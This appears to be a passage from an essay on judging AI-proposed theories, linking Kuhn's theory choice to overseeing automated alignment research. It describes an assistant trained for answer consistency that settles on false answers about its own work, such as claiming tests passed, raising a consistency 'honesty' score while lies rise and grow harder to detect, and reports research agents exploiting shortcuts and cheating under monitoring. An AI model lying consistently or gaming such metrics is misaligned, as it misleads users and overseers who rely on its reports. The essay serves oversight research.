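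Even in accuracy, two rival theories can each have an advantage. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of phlogiston had hardly tried to do. But the phlogiston theory, unlike the oxygen theory, explained why metals are more alike than the ores they come from. A chemist had to decide which success mattered more. Simplicity didn't settle the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy either. To explain the general pattern of a planet's motion, Copernicus needed one circle and Ptolemy needed two, but calculating an exact position took about as much work in either system.

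The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *methodological incommensurability*, which is distinct from the problem of translating terms. Scientists who compare two theories may have to weigh values that have changed over time, without a fixed rule for doing so. A new theory can also change which questions people expect an answer to. Many scientists at first rejected Newton's theory because it did not explain why bodies attract each other. Those who accepted it stopped treating this as a proper scientific question, until general relativity offered an answer.

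Some philosophers think Kuhn made the standards sound too much like personal preferences. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, argues that scientific standards deserve respect because they are reliable ways of reaching the truth, though scientists still need judgement to weigh them. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "values" because it suggests that scientists are free to choose their standards. This is a good objection where safety is concerned. Two overseers may disagree about the importance of simplicity, but their disagreement doesn't affect whether an assistant will tell its users that a test passed when it failed. But the overseers also have to agree that this would be dishonest, and a new theory of honesty could imply that it isn't.

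### A rising honesty score and more lies

Suppose an AI system proposes that an assistant is honest if it gives the same answer however someone words the question. This proposal is attractive because liars often contradict themselves, the definition is simple, and overseers can apply it to work they can't check, since they don't need to know the right answer. The system adds that asking what an assistant "really believes" is pointless, so its theory doesn't have to answer that question.

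A developer tries out the definition by asking an assistant 100 questions about its own work, such as "Did you run all the tests?" Each question is worded in two ways, and the assistant has the information to answer every one correctly. The developer then trains the assistant to be more consistent and asks the questions again.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered truthfully both times | 70 | 70 |
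| Questions answered truthfully once and falsely once | 20 | 2 |
| Questions answered falsely both times | 10 | 28 |
| Honesty on the new definition | 80% | 98% |
| False answers, out of 200 | 40 | 58 |

The assistant has stopped contradicting itself on 18 questions by settling on the false answer, perhaps because users liked it better. By the new definition, its honesty has risen from 80% to 98%, but the share of its answers that are false has also risen, from 20% to 29%. The lies are also harder to find, because the contradictions that might have exposed them have nearly disappeared.

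The statement "honesty rose from 80% to 98%" is correct under the new definition, and someone could make it without intending to mislead. The definition also does well on several of Kuhn's standards, since it is simple, covers tasks of every kind, and could lead to plenty of new research.

### Ways to check a new definition

Relativity gives almost the same answers as Newton's theory at everyday speeds. Overseers could similarly require a new definition to agree with the old one where the old one works. They would collect cases in which people already know whether an assistant lied, and check whether the new definition classifies them correctly. If the collection included a few lies that an assistant told consistently, they would expose the problem with the consistency definition. But if every liar in the collection had contradicted itself, the definition would pass.

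A better definition should disagree with the old one somewhere, or there would be little reason to adopt it. For example, a new definition of dishonesty might count an assistant as dishonest for misleading people with carefully chosen true statements. So overseers can't reject a definition just because it changes some verdicts. They have to examine those cases and decide which verdict suits the purpose of the measure, as the ministry had to do with its lizards.

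Developers could also report results in both the old terms and the new. A report that "consistency rose from 80% to 98%, and false answers rose from 20% to 29%" would mislead few people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took a similar precaution when they had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in models. They measured deception, unsupported claims and concealed uncertainty separately, although people might call all three dishonest.

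For each kind of behaviour, Chen and colleagues used several tests and scored the agents on the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect result on one of two tests, and none of the gap on the other, would score zero instead of the 45% that an ordinary average would give. This makes it harder to use a success on one test to obscure a failure on another. But people can report results in the old terms only if they can still apply the old measure. When an assistant's work is too difficult to check, they can't count its false answers, and that is when they are most tempted to use a measure like consistency.

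A useful definition should also help people predict what an assistant will do in new situations. The developer has to keep those situations hidden from the agents that propose the definition. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, found that strong and weak models both got nearly full marks on the tests they could see, and only hidden tests showed how much worse the weaker models' programs were. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents' top-ranked methods also improved results for all ten kinds of behaviour on a test the agents had not seen.

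Hidden tests can miss a flaw that affects old and new situations alike. Wen and colleagues found that some of their agents' shortcuts also worked on harder mathematics and coding questions, because these contained the same accidental patterns as the original questions. One shortcut was to pick the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was usually right. Other methods did not transfer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' second-best method worked in mathematics but worsened results in coding, and that a trial on one of the company's own large models produced no significant improvement.

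Overseers also have to choose what to predict. They should predict how often the assistant will admit that a test failed, rather than how consistent it will be next month, even if the consistency score can predict the latter very accurately.

Another team could repeat the research independently. If it gets the new definition, it will confirm that honesty rose to 98%, but if it gets only the question "Does this assistant lie about its work?", it has a good chance of finding the lies. Copies of one AI model would make a poor second team because their ideas may be too similar. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. Chen and colleagues likewise report that 98% of their agents' methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach. A team of people, or another company's model, would provide better evidence, though all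 of them may share some assumptions.

The strictest check is to refuse any claim that an AI system cannot restate in terms the overseers already understand. If the system had to restate "98% honest" without the word "honest", it might write "gives the same answer to both versions of 98 questions out of 100". Most overseers would see that this score doesn't measure whether the answers are true. However, a system that is good at predicting what people find convincing could produce a restatement that is clear and wrong, as the human simulator did in the vault.

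Overseers would exclude good theories if they demanded a full translation into familiar concepts. Einstein could not have expressed the relativity of simultaneity in Newton's terms, but he could say what clocks would show. Overseers would do better to demand that an AI state consequences of its theory that they can check.

### Carlsmith's case for optimism

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people have a real chance of evaluating alignment research done by AIs well enough. He groups research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only have to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science they rely on experiments and mathematics. In what he calls *conceptual research*, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and their record there is much weaker. Relativity changed some of the most basic concepts in physics,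 but it is not conceptual research in this sense, because people could check it with experiments and mathematics. If that is right, a new concept is a serious obstacle only when people cannot check the claims that use it in these ways.

Much alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith would automate that part first and use it to improve oversight of the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists who don't know string theory can reach those results with the model's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who missed them on their own can find them with AI help. Carlsmith also sets a lower bar than many pessimists do. The AIs doing the research only have to match the best human experts, so overseers would not yet have to judge a superintelligence's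 work.

Results from 2026 mostly support Carlsmith's view of experimental work. Chen and colleagues compared their agents' methods with ideas from 28 human researchers on seven kinds of bad behaviour. The agents did better on all seven, though the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. A monitoring system detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts, and none of those attempts became a reported method.

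*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) even found that pressure to score well does not necessarily make cheating worse. A process selected successive versions of its AI agents by a numerical grade, and later versions exploited flaws less often on a different kind of task. The study could not identify which changes were responsible. In both experiments, people had set the tests in advance, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

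Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith adds that ethics may be especially hard to evaluate, and that good answers may depend more on human attitudes than on objective facts. Relativity may therefore be a misleading model for changing the meaning of "honest", since no experiment could show whether a doctor who leaves out a frightening statistic is being dishonest or kind.

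Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that AI researchers will emerge from many small improvements to existing models, so developers can adapt their safeguards along the way. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the stronger view that current models are already well enough aligned to take over the work. Small steps make sudden surprises less likely, but they can add up. If each of ten generations of AI researchers changes how the definition of honesty applies to a different 2% of cases, the final definition will disagree with the original on 20% of cases, although no single change looked alarming. Developers can guard against this by comparing each new definition with the original as well as with the previous one.

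### What it costs to refuse

Carlsmith wants to automate the research mainly because human researchers are scarce and slow. Safety research may fall behind if it waits for people to understand every step while AI systems speed up work on AI capabilities. Rejecting a sound theory also leaves the old one in use. If an AI system's new definition would catch assistants that mislead people with true statements, a developer that rejects it will keep deploying misleading assistants that pass the old test.

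Developers might have to refuse fewer theories if they rewarded AI agents for research that people can follow. Wen and colleagues say that they can still understand their agents' ideas, and that checking them takes far less time than thinking of them would. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand and check if developers reward only results, and suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method before seeing any results, and had another AI model reject descriptions that did not match the code. This check would help catch careless or misleading descriptions. But rewarding agents for explanations that people find clear could still favour explanations that only seem clear.

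A developer could also let a measure that people do not fully understand count against deployment but not in favour of it. The developer would wait and investigate if an assistant passed the older tests but did badly on this measure, and would not deploy an assistant that failed the older tests, however well it did on this one. The consistency score would have been useful in this role, since the assistant's 20 contradictions were real evidence of lying. The score did harm because the developer trained the assistant to raise it and then treated the higher score as proof of honesty. But false alarms would cause delays, which a company racing its competitors may be unwilling to accept.
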